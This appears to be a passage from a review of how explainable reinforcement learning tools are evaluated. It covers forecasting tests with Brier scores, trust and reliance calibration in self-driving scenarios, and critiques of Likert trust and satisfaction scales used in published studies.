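Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked people what several agents could and could not do. The agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs to reach a lily pad. One agent was tuned to play well. Another, the high-vision agent, detected cars from so far away that it became overcautious. A third, the fear-water agent, lost 10,000 points during training for dying in the river, while the others lost 200, and it learned never to cross. The researchers recorded 2,000 test games of each agent.

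| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |

The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six sets of videos showing the three agents side by side, with the method of selecting clips for each set drawn at random from 11. The researchers told participants that the players were different in every set and led them to believe the players were human. Participants marked the regions where each player needed more practice. They also rated, on five-point scales, whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

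Sequeira and Gervasio scored the practice question by comparing how often participants picked each region with how often the agent died there. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for entirely different ones. None of the clip-selection methods gave participants a correct picture of all three agents. Participants thought the fear-water agent needed about equal practice everywhere, but its difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

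The answer key contradicts that diagnosis, because an agent that refuses to enter the river never dies there. Participants who correctly marked the river therefore moved the group's answer further from the key. The key also omits lives lost by running out of moves, which make up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses and 40% of the fear-water agent's. Finally, the comparison pools the whole group's answers, so a group can match the key even if none of its members does. For example, if half the participants mark only the road and the rest mark only the river, their pooled answer exactly matches the key for an agent that dies equally often in both.

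The scores for the fear-water agent's overall ability have another flaw. The agent never got past level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its results did not vary. The researchers measured the distance between the distribution of ratings and the distribution of results, again from 0 to 1. A distribution with no spread is almost 1 away from any set of ratings that varies, whatever the average rating. The reported distances are therefore 0.98 or 0.99 for all 11 kinds of summary, and they do not measure what participants understood.

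### Forecasting success and failure

Researchers can test this more directly by having people predict whether the agent will succeed in situations they have not seen, then scoring those predictions against the agent's measured success rate. For the roundabout car, researchers would define situations by features such as traffic, weather and the position of a cyclist, and run the agent about 200 times in each. A measured success rate of 80% would then have a standard error of just under 3 percentage points.

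The test should include situations where the agent usually succeeds and others where it usually fails, preferably paired so that the two situations in each pair look equally difficult to a person. Without such pairs, participants could score well by assuming that whatever is hard for a human driver is hard for the agent.

Participants would use the tool for a fixed time. Then, without it, they would see the opening seconds of each new situation and answer a question such as "Out of 100 drives that start like this, how many will end safely?", with no feedback until the end. A no-explanation group would watch the same recordings and answer the same questions. Researchers should tell both groups the agent's average success rate across the test, so that any advantage has to come from knowing which situations the agent fails in.

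The simplest score counts a forecast above 50 as a prediction of success and checks it against the more common outcome. This ignores how sure people are, and there is no right answer when the agent succeeds about half the time. The Brier score, which meteorologists use for weather forecasts, avoids both problems. It is the average of $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability of success and $o$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected score for one situation is

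$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is smallest when the forecast equals the true success rate, so people do best by giving their honest estimate. The second term comes from the agent's inconsistency, and no forecaster can reduce it.

Suppose that three people forecast the same four situations. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Measured success rate | Knows the weak spot | Knows only the average | Trusts the car everywhere |
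|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Cyclist in the outer lane | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Cyclist in the inner lane | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Usual outcome predicted | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.095 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The first person's expected score for the cyclist in the inner lane is $(0.20-0.10)^2 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.10$, and the third person's is $(0.95-0.10)^2 + 0.09 = 0.81$. A perfect forecaster would average 0.089 over the four situations, so the first person has almost nothing left to learn about those situations.

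Two of the three people correctly predicted the usual outcome in 75% of the situations without knowing anything about where the car fails. They would have got only half right if the test had included equal numbers of situations where the car usually succeeds and where it usually fails. The Brier score also distinguishes the person who knows the car's average success rate from the one who trusts the car everywhere, which matters if the overly trusting person is going to ride in it.

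Researchers should calculate a score for each participant before comparing groups, because one person's forecasts are not independent of each other. They should also compare the average forecast with the average success rate. A tool that teaches a limitation will lower forecasts mainly where the agent fails, while one that only makes people more pessimistic about the agent will lower them everywhere.

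### How the choice of clips affects what people infer

People's forecasts will depend on which moments the tool has shown them, and Sequeira and Gervasio's study gives some idea of how much. The table shows the divergence between the regions where participants thought an agent needed practice and those where it died. It leaves out the fear-water agent because of the problem with its answer key. A "best" moment is one the agent values at least as highly as any that could come next, and a "worst" moment is one it values no more highly than any that could come next.

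| Clips shown | Optimised | High-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Worst moments | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Half best, half worst | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Common situations | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people and that a mixture is better. Their results for a mixture of common and rare situations support this, but the mixture of best and worst moments gave the poorest result of all 11 methods for the optimised agent. Participants were about equally confident whichever clips they saw, so they had little sense of when the selection was misleading them.

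*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared clips of typical moments with clips of important ones, where the agent's best action was worth much more than its second best. The 133 participants watched agents playing Pacman with different rewards, such as one that earned points only for power pills. Participants described each agent's strategy and chose, from six objects, up to three they thought mattered most to the agent. Those who saw important moments did significantly better than those who saw typical ones. In most cases, saliency maps laid over the clips made no significant difference.

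These results don't conflict with the Frogger study, because the questions were different. Moments when Pacman must choose between a pill and safety show which one the agent prioritizes, but not how often it gets caught.

A small set of clips can't reliably show how often an agent fails. If a car fails in 5% of drives, four random clips will include no failures 81% of the time, while choosing four clips because they show failures leaves out all the successful drives. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short description of what the clips represent. A single unusual clip can also sway a result, so researchers need more than one set of clips per tool. Huber and colleagues made 10 different sets of typical clips and assigned them to participants at random.

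### Situations the tool never showed

A user who has watched the car fail with a cyclist in the inner lane can predict the same failure from memory. A user who knows the limitation should also be able to predict failures at a different roundabout, and perhaps with a kind of road user that never appeared in the recordings.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a modest test of transfer. Their 81 participants predicted which way an agent would go in a small grid containing a goal and coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. The researchers designed the first episode so that everyone would predict wrongly. Participants then saw the correct answer, and most also got an explanation, such as a sentence saying that one route passed near dangerous blue obstacles. The same shapes stayed dangerous in the next two episodes.

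| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence about what influenced the agent | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average action values for both routes | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Someone guessing between two options each time would get both right 25% of the time, so even people without an explanation had probably learned something from the correct answers. People given a sentence did significantly better than people given no explanation, but not significantly better than people given either of the other two kinds of explanation. The test also required little transfer, because the sentence came close to stating the rule participants needed in the later episodes.

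A forecasting test could measure how well users' knowledge transfers to situations increasingly unlike those the tool showed. Researchers would test participants on situations the tool had shown, new examples of the same kinds, and kinds they had kept out of the tool's recordings, and report a separate Brier score for each set. If participants did well on the first set but no better than the no-explanation group on the last, this would suggest that they remember the clips but don't understand the condition that causes the failures.

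Some tools are designed to fill this gap. Frost and colleagues, as summarised by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, trained a separate exploration policy to produce examples of how an agent behaves in situations it did not meet in training. Researchers studying such a tool would have to check which situations it had reached before calling any test situation new.

People can also overgeneralize from a failure they have learned about. Someone who learns that the car ignores cyclists in the inner lane may wrongly expect it to ignore motorcycles there too. The unfamiliar situations therefore need to include some that resemble a known failure but that the agent handles correctly. Otherwise, a participant who predicts failure whenever anything looks strange would score very well.

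## How is trust in an agent measured?

Studies of trust have to measure how people feel about an agent and whether they let it act, as well as what they know about it. For example, a passenger may let a self-driving car drive where they expect it to fail, or keep taking the wheel despite knowing that the car almost never fails. Researchers use the word "trust" for knowledge, feelings and reliance alike, which makes their results hard to compare.

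### Attitude, reliance and calibration

The most common definition of trust comes from Lee and See (2004), who wrote about automation in general. They define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a self-driving car in control. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) conclude that a study which records only reliance has not measured trust. People may rely on a car they don't trust because a broken arm keeps them from driving, or take the wheel from a car they do trust because they enjoy driving.

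Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's performance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that Lee and See distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches what the system can do, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is how finely trust varies with the context. For example, a passenger who trusts a self-driving car at roundabouts except when a cyclist is in the inner lane shows high specificity. Too much trust leads to over-reliance (misuse), and too little leads to under-reliance (disuse).

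Trust can also match performance by luck. A passenger who trusts a good car because it has leather seats would trust a bad car with the same seats just as much. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adopts a definition under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper describes the typical test as changing how trustworthy a tool is and measuring whether people's reliance changes too. Distrust can also be warranted, if the agent's poor performance causes it.

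*I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how machines can give people assurances, argues that researchers should calibrate people's behaviour rather than their trust. This seems right for safety, because a person's doubts about an agent can prevent an accident only if they change what the person does. Attitudes still matter for the design of a tool, since they help explain why people rely on an agent or refuse to.

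### Why higher trust is the wrong target

Suppose one car completes 80% of its drives safely and another only 20%. Passengers take 100 drives with each and decide before every drive whether to let the car drive or take over. They cannot tell in advance which of a car's drives will go wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

| | No explanation | Persuasive tool | Informative tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the good car drive | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
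| Let the poor car drive | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Over-reliance: let a car drive when it would fail | 60 | 90 | 34 |
| Under-reliance: took over when the car would have been safe | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 | 58 |

With the persuasive tool, 90 drives with the good car produce 18 failures and 90 with the poor car produce 72. The tool removes 30 needless takeovers but adds 30 failures. The informative tool is by far the best of the three, but a study that treated more reliance as success would rank it last because it lowers average reliance slightly, from 60% to 55%.

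A study with only the good car would have found no difference between the two tools, because passengers let that car drive 90 times with each. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) likewise concludes from Lee and See's work that an explanation should make trust match what a robot can do, which sometimes means lowering trust.

### What the questionnaires ask

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Researchers most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes its 12 items as ranging from deceit to reliability and integrity. Seven items express trust and five express distrust. The scale's developers found that people who scored high on one usually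 scored low on the other, and concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all 12.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and asked for ratings on the scale. A model with one dimension fitted the answers poorly, while a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. An earlier validation by Spain and colleagues had found the same split for automation. Some of the split may come from wording, since people often answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. In either case, a single average can give people with different attitudes nearly the same score. On a 7-point scale, someone who marks 5 on every trust item and every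 distrust item scores 4.2 overall, while someone with no opinion who marks 4 throughout scores 4.0.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), whose work is reviewed in *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), report more favourable evidence. They validated the same 12-item scale, under the name Trust in Automation Scale, for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. This is compatible with the finding about two dimensions, because a score can change with trustworthiness and still mix two attitudes. Intentions are also self-reported, so the result doesn't establish that the scale predicts what people do.

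Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues built a trust scale for explainable AI, which they published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They based it on Jian and colleagues' scale and adapted some items from others. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reproduces five of its items, which ask whether the user:

- is confident in the tool and feels that it works well
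- finds its outputs very predictable
- can count on it to be correct all the time
- feels safe that relying on it will give the right answers
- finds it efficient, in that it works very quickly

Several of these items fit reinforcement learning agents badly. If a car fails in 10% of drives, a well-informed user has to give it a low rating for being correct all the time. A passenger who learns that the car always fails to detect cyclists in the inner lane can predict its behavior better but has more reason to take over, so predictability can rise as reliance falls. Speed matters little when the danger is a collision. Researchers who average the items can therefore miss a change in the belief that an explanation was meant to correct.

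Trust ratings and performance are also measured in different units. If a car completes 80% of its drives safely, neither 4 nor 6 out of 7 is the correct trust rating. Ratings can show resolution, meaning that people rate a good agent higher than a poor one, but they can't show whether the level of trust is right. A forecast of how many drives will end safely can show this, because it can be compared with the actual number.

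A single rating of a single agent can't show whether people's trust is well placed. In the "trust calibration task" in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), people rate their trust in an agent on a 5-point scale. The study reports one rating from each of 50 participants, given after they had used a decision tree to work out four actions of a Pacman agent. The highest rating means that the participant would fully rely on the tree's decisions. The study had no poor agent for comparison, so a high average could mean either that people had judged the tree well or that they would have trusted anything with clear rules.

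### Does better understanding raise trust?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested understanding and trust as separate hypotheses. The paper's tool uses a graph of causes and effects in StarCraft II to answer questions about why an agent did or did not take an action. For example, if a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the tool answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the graph by hand, and the tool learned the strength of each link while the agent trained.

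The study assigned 120 people evenly to four groups. One group received short causal explanations and another received more detailed ones. A third was told only which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth watched the game without explanations. After five clips with their group's explanations, if any, participants watched eight more and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

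The first hypothesis was that causal explanations improve understanding. The averages were 10.9 for short causal explanations, 10.2 for detailed ones, 9.0 for relevant variables and 8.5 for no explanation (p = 0.003 for the overall difference). Short causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034), but detailed ones did not differ significantly from either.

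Madumal and colleagues' second hypothesis was that better understanding promotes trust. Participants completed Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale at the end, and there were no significant differences between the groups in how confident, predictable, reliable or safe participants rated the agent. In the abstract, Madumal and colleagues nevertheless state that causal explanations did better on trust as well as understanding. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

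Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. The second possibility undermines the hypothesis. If the agent plays badly, people who understand it better ought to trust it less, so a rise in trust would have been a bad result. A study with one agent can't settle this. The analysis also compares the groups' trust ratings without checking whether the individuals who predicted best also trusted the agent most, which would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

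### When "trust" means comprehension

The *xSRL* study uses "trust" in another sense, to mean whether people can comprehend an explanation. Its agents steer past obstacles towards a goal while an attacker forces some of their actions. Local explanations give the expected reward and the risk at particular moments, while global explanations summarise the whole policy in a graph. *xSRL* adds the local values to that graph. Participants said what an agent would probably do in a high-risk situation, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the share of correct answers across all three questions.

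| Explanation | Unsafe agents (no safety mechanism) | Safe agents (with one) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Global | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.37% | 77.4% |

According to the paper, these results confirm that the combination works better than either kind alone. But for unsafe agents, the score was 60.37% (163 of 270 answers) both with and without local explanations added to the graph. For safe agents, adding them raised the score by ten answers out of 270, and the paper reports no significance test. The lack of improvement for unsafe agents matters more than the small gain for safe ones, because unsafe agents are the ones people must avoid over-relying on. The scores also combine three questions, so they don't show how many people wrongly expected an unsafe agent to succeed.

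Participants then chose the safer of two agents, one of which had a safety mechanism. Averaged over three such mechanisms, 70% chose correctly with local explanations, 84% with global ones and 81% with both. This choice comes closer to measuring trust, but participants could have made it correctly from outcomes alone, because they had watched videos of an agent failing without protection and succeeding with it.

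### Choosing which agent should act

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, asked participants to choose between agents for a given goal. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One learned to hunt blue ghosts, which earn the most points, another to eat power pills, and the third to stay away from ghosts. For each pair, participants chose which agent should play on their behalf to score more points and which should play to survive longer, without seeing scores or remaining lives. The researchers determined the right answers by having each agent play 50 games, and dropped one of the six comparisons because the two agents survived for almost equally long.

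All participants saw five important game situations for each agent, along with the action it chose. Two of the three groups also had a slider that gradually changed each situation into one where the agent would act differently. One group's images came from the new GANterfactual-RL method, and the other's came from the method that Olson and colleagues had tested on Space Invaders. Before choosing between agents, participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, for up to three points.

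| | No explanation | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Mean understanding score, out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

People who saw the new method's images scored roughly twice as high on understanding as people who saw no explanation (p = 0.001), but they were not significantly better at choosing agents (one-sided p = 0.852). Because the test checked only for an improvement, a p-value above 0.5 means that the group with no explanation chose better in this sample, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

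Part of the gain in understanding may come from the exclusions. Huber and colleagues removed participants who never looked at the explanations, but this rule could not apply to the group that received none. The analysis therefore included all 30 members of that group but left out seven of the 30 people assigned to the new method. Those seven probably included some of the least attentive participants.

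Huber and colleagues point out that to choose the better agent, people need to know both the agents' strategies and which strategy scores more points. Players tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. Someone might therefore understand both agents and still pick the wrong one because they misjudge how points are scored in Pacman. The images were also unreliable. Only 46% to 59% of those the new method generated for the Pacman agents changed the agent's action as intended.

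Choosing the better of two agents shows that a person can rank them, but the person might still trust both far too much. Studies can check for this by offering a third option, such as playing the game oneself.

### Judging whether feedback helped

People face a related choice when an agent changes. Developers and users can correct an agent's behaviour, but the corrected policy may be worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people notice when it is. Their agent moved around a grid. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step.

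In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then picked the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections so far. In three of the four groups, participants watched the old and new policies side by side and accepted or rejected the update. One group saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers call this third version a salient-contrast demonstration. The control group learned only that the agent had been updated and could not accept or reject the update. The analysis covered 280 people.

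In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board and 65% improved its average over 18 boards. When an update made that average worse, people who saw the feedback board rejected it only 42.0% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that updates can do harm. People who saw contrasting demonstrations rejected 72.7% of these harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a bias towards assuming that feedback helps. That is probably part of the explanation, but some people also saw misleading evidence. An update can improve the agent on the feedback board and make it worse elsewhere, so someone who accepts it after watching only that board has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a poor sample. People in this group were the best at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they saw. Researchers could isolate the bias by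 asking people to judge an update before they see any demonstration.

The published significance tests also overstate the precision of the overall comparison. A Mann–Whitney statistic cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 73 people in the contrast group and 62 in the feedback-board group, the maximum is 4,526, but Solomon and colleagues report 24,771. The test must have counted each person's decisions as if they came from different people. The 31-point gap on harmful updates is so large that it would probably still be significant in a better analysis.

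After the fifth round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The contrast group delegated most often, significantly more than the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not significantly more than the feedback-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078). More delegation alone is weak evidence of calibrated trust, particularly because this group also ended up with the best agents. Within the contrast group, however, people who delegated had significantly better agents than those who chose to play (p = 0.006), which is better evidence of calibration. No other group showed this pattern.

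Whether a participant should delegate to the agent depends on how well that participant plays. Participants on average rated the agent as less skilled than themselves, and many may have been correct. Someone who would score 5 should delegate to a good agent that scores 10, but someone who would score 12 should not. Comparing each participant's average score with their agent's would show who chose correctly.

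### Overriding the agent and working alongside it

A single choice for a whole game shows little about when people trust an agent. Researchers can learn more by having participants watch the agent drive a simulated car and letting them take control at any time. These overrides can be scored like fault reports, where the hit rate is the share of approaching failures in which participants take over and the false alarm rate is the share of safe moments in which they do. Researchers can find out what the car would have done without an override by replaying the situation in the simulator.

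Counting how often people go along with an agent is a poorer measure of trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers have used such counts for both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. But the counts can include cases where people did not rely on the agent, such as when a car brakes and the person in it would have braked anyway. One remedy is to ask participants for their own decision first and then record whether they switch after seeing the agent's.

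In a third kind of test, people act alongside the agent, as they did when they drove among LangXRL's cars. The team's score is easy to collect and matters in practice, but it depends on other things besides trust, such as the person's own skill. Suppose half of all drives are easy and half are hard, and a car completes every easy drive and 60% of the hard ones. A weak driver succeeds in 70% of drives, whether easy or hard. If she leaves the easy drives to the car and takes over for the hard ones, the team succeeds in 85% of drives. A strong driver who succeeds in 85% of drives and never lets the car drive gets the same score, even though he relies on the car too little and she relies on it exactly when she should. He would succeed in 92.5% of drives if he trusted the car with the easy ones.

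Practice causes the same confusion, and it may have raised scores in the LangXRL test. Researchers therefore need to know how well each person does alone before and after using the tool, how well the agent does alone in each kind of situation, and who was in control at each moment. When participants can't hand over control, as in the LangXRL test, researchers could instead record whether participants leave room for a car that is about to make a mistake.

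### What a test of calibration needs

A study of calibration has to include situations in which people should rely on the agent and situations in which they should not. It can use a good agent and a poor one, or a single agent in easy and hard situations. Researchers need to measure success rates in advance over many runs, and should hide these rates from participants unless the tool itself displays them.

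One agent should perform better than participants can themselves, and the other worse. If people complete 95% of drives safely, they should take over from both the 80% car and the 20% car, but a study with these cars would wrongly count taking over from the 80% car as under-reliance. The poor agent should not be so obviously bad that everyone rejects it.

Let $R$ be the share of decisions in which people rely on an agent. The effect of a tool on resolution is then

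$$\Delta = (R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{poor}})_{\text{tool}} - (R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{poor}})_{\text{no explanation}}.$$

In the example of the two cars, $\Delta$ is 0 for the persuasive tool and 70 percentage points for the informative one. Researchers should report all four rates along with $\Delta$, because the same value could come from more reliance on the good agent or less on the poor one. They should also count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, since a needless takeover usually does much less harm than a crash.

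A design with two agents can still miss poor specificity, because passengers may learn that one car is better overall and then trust it everywhere, including in the few situations where it is dangerous. If researchers can run only one design, testing a single agent in easy and hard situations is probably better for studying passengers, who seldom choose their car's policy but often have to decide when to take over.

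### Trust over time and after a failure

A single measurement at the end of a session, as in the policy-update study, does not show how trust developed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as a combination of prior expectations and observed behaviour, and describes how people revise their trust after striking successes or failures. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust, calls for measurements before, during and after people interact with a system. Measuring trust beforehand is useful because someone who already has great faith in self-driving cars may trust one highly regardless of the explanation. Repeated questionnaires interrupt the task, so it is more practical to record reliance on every drive and ask for ratings only a few times.

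A visible failure should reduce trust, but the right amount depends on what the user learns from it. Suppose a passenger has watched a self-driving car make 20 drives, 18 of them safe, and then sees it crash. The observed success rate falls from 90% to 86%, so if the crash fits no particular pattern, the passenger should be only slightly more cautious. If an explanation shows that the car ignored a cyclist in the inner lane, the passenger should stop relying on the car whenever a cyclist is in that lane and otherwise rely on it as before. A study that measures only overall trust would record a modest drop in both cases.

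Conversely, people may keep trusting an agent when they should not. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which users kept trusting AI systems after updates had reduced their performance. They also cite a study by Pareek and colleagues in which merely telling people that a model had changed helped to restore trust after failures. Restored trust is warranted only if the update fixed the problem. A study of trust repair therefore needs one agent that has been fixed and one that participants are only told has been fixed. Otherwise, a method could score well just by reassuring people.

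To measure overreaction, researchers could show everyone the same 20 drives, including one crash, but place the crash third for half the participants and eighteenth for the rest. Both groups would finish with the same evidence about the car, so they should rely on it about equally in later drives. If those who saw the crash recently rely on the car much less, they are giving the crash too much weight, and a useful explanation tool should narrow the gap.

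## How should Likert ratings be written and analysed?

Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the statement "I find the XRL methods help me pinpoint some limitations of RL agents." A single rating is weak evidence about something as complex as understanding, and this wording makes it easy to agree. Researchers can fix both problems with more and better items, but they also need an analysis that suits ordered answers.

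### One item or a scale

A Likert item is one statement with ordered response options. A Likert scale is a set of items about the same attitude, and researchers add up their scores. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, examined 110 papers on human-robot interaction and found that 29% called a single item a scale. Several items measure an attitude more reliably than one, because accidents that affect single answers, such as a misread word, tend to cancel out. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for a complex attitude and at most 40 in a whole survey, since people get careless after several minutes.

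Reliability is how repeatable a scale's results are. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the summed score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If answers rise and fall together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers typically accept 0.7 or above.

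Alpha assumes that every item reflects the attitude equally strongly. An alternative, omega, estimates how strongly each item reflects it (the item's loading). For four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, omega is 0.75 and alpha is 0.74, so the choice makes little difference in this case.

A high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure one thing. If four items concerned clarity and four concerned the interface, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, alpha for all eight would still be 0.82. Factor analysis, which groups items by how their answers vary together, would reveal the two groups.

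A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, items about a car's weak spots could reliably measure developers' confidence without being a valid measure of their knowledge.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI*, the source of the trust scale that Madumal and colleagues used, also contains the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After using it, participants rate eight statements on five labelled points. The statements say that:

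- they understand the explanation of how the system works
- the explanation is satisfying
- it has sufficient detail
- it seems complete
- it tells them how to use the system
- it is useful to their goals
- it shows how accurate the system is
- it lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

There is little evidence that the scale is valid. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues converted the answers to a ratio from −1 to +1, counting both of the first two answers as support. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, which is below the 0.50 minimum the paper cites.

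The paper reports an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are hard to reconcile, because eight items with that average correlation should have an alpha of about 0.95. The paper also doesn't state whose answers were used to calculate alpha. If they were the 35 experts' judgements, alpha doesn't measure how consistently users rate explanations.

Finally, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of topics such as cruise control. The total scores averaged 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad ones, but eight five-point items can't total more than 40, so the volunteers probably used a different version of the scale. The printed test statistic, $F = 0.455$, also doesn't match the reported p-value of just under 0.08, although 4.55 would. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details,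 so even a correct result would show only that people can recognise a very poor explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers complain that XRL researchers often apply Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without any grounding in survey design. They also warn that ratings may be sensitive to how researchers phrase questions. Researchers have to reword some items to name their own system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) refers to "the trained model" and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) to "the machine learner". But small changes can alter a question's meaning. The experts judged an item about understanding the explanation, while participants in these two studies rated whether they understood, or knew, how the model works. A passenger can understand the sentence "I brake to avoid the pedestrian" without understanding the car's policy.

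Shortening the scale makes it less reliable. An alpha of 0.86 for eight items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.43. With the same average correlation, four items would have an alpha of 0.75 and two would have 0.60. Wu and colleagues' item on whether a tool gives "sufficient details" closely resembles the scale's item on detail, but they used it alone, and internal consistency can't be calculated for a single item. Researchers who use part of the scale should choose the items before collecting data and report alpha for their own participants.

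Researchers can also look for a different scale. The HRI Scale Database, described in *Need a scale for your research*, has expert ratings of published human-robot interaction scales on 13 criteria. A scale earns a point when its paper includes some information about a step in its development, so a high rating means that the paper covers many of these steps, not necessarily that the results were good.

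### Rewriting a leading item

Wu and colleagues' statement about limitations is worded as if help is what participants should report. A developer who found one trivial limitation could honestly agree with it because of the word "some". It doesn't specify the tool or the task, and people in a no-explanation condition couldn't answer it.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement researchers give them. Schrum and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a positive statement and 60% agreed with its negative version. A question that names both directions avoids this:

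*In the driving replay you have just searched, how easy or difficult was it to tell in which situations the car would fail?*

Participants would choose from seven labelled answers, from "very difficult" to "very easy". The question covers one idea and one task they have just finished, and it works equally well for people who had no explanations.

If researchers want a Likert scale, they could write several statements about the same replay:

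| Draft item | Scoring |
|---|---|
| I could tell in which situations the car was likely to fail. | As marked |
| I could tell in which situations the car was likely to drive safely. | As marked |
| I could describe to a colleague what leads to the car's mistakes. | As marked |
| The car's mistakes seemed unpredictable to me. | Reversed |

Each Likert item should contain one idea. Wu and colleagues' statement for end users combined two, knowing when the agent works and knowing how to collaborate with it. A passenger who knows that a self-driving car ignores cyclists, but not what to do about it, can't answer correctly with a single rating.

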